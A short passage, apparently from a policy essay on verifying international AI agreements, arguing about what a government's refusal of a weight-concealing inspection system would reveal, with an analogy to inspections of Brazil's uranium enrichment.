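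A working system would still help outsiders judge why a government refuses inspection, as the plan to measure Brazil's uranium without exposing its centrifuges did. A government that says it is only protecting its companies' code and weights should accept a system that keeps both hidden. If it refused, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it objected on principle or was hiding a violation. They cannot infer this yet, because a government could honestly say that it does not trust equipment nobody has tested against a hostile state.
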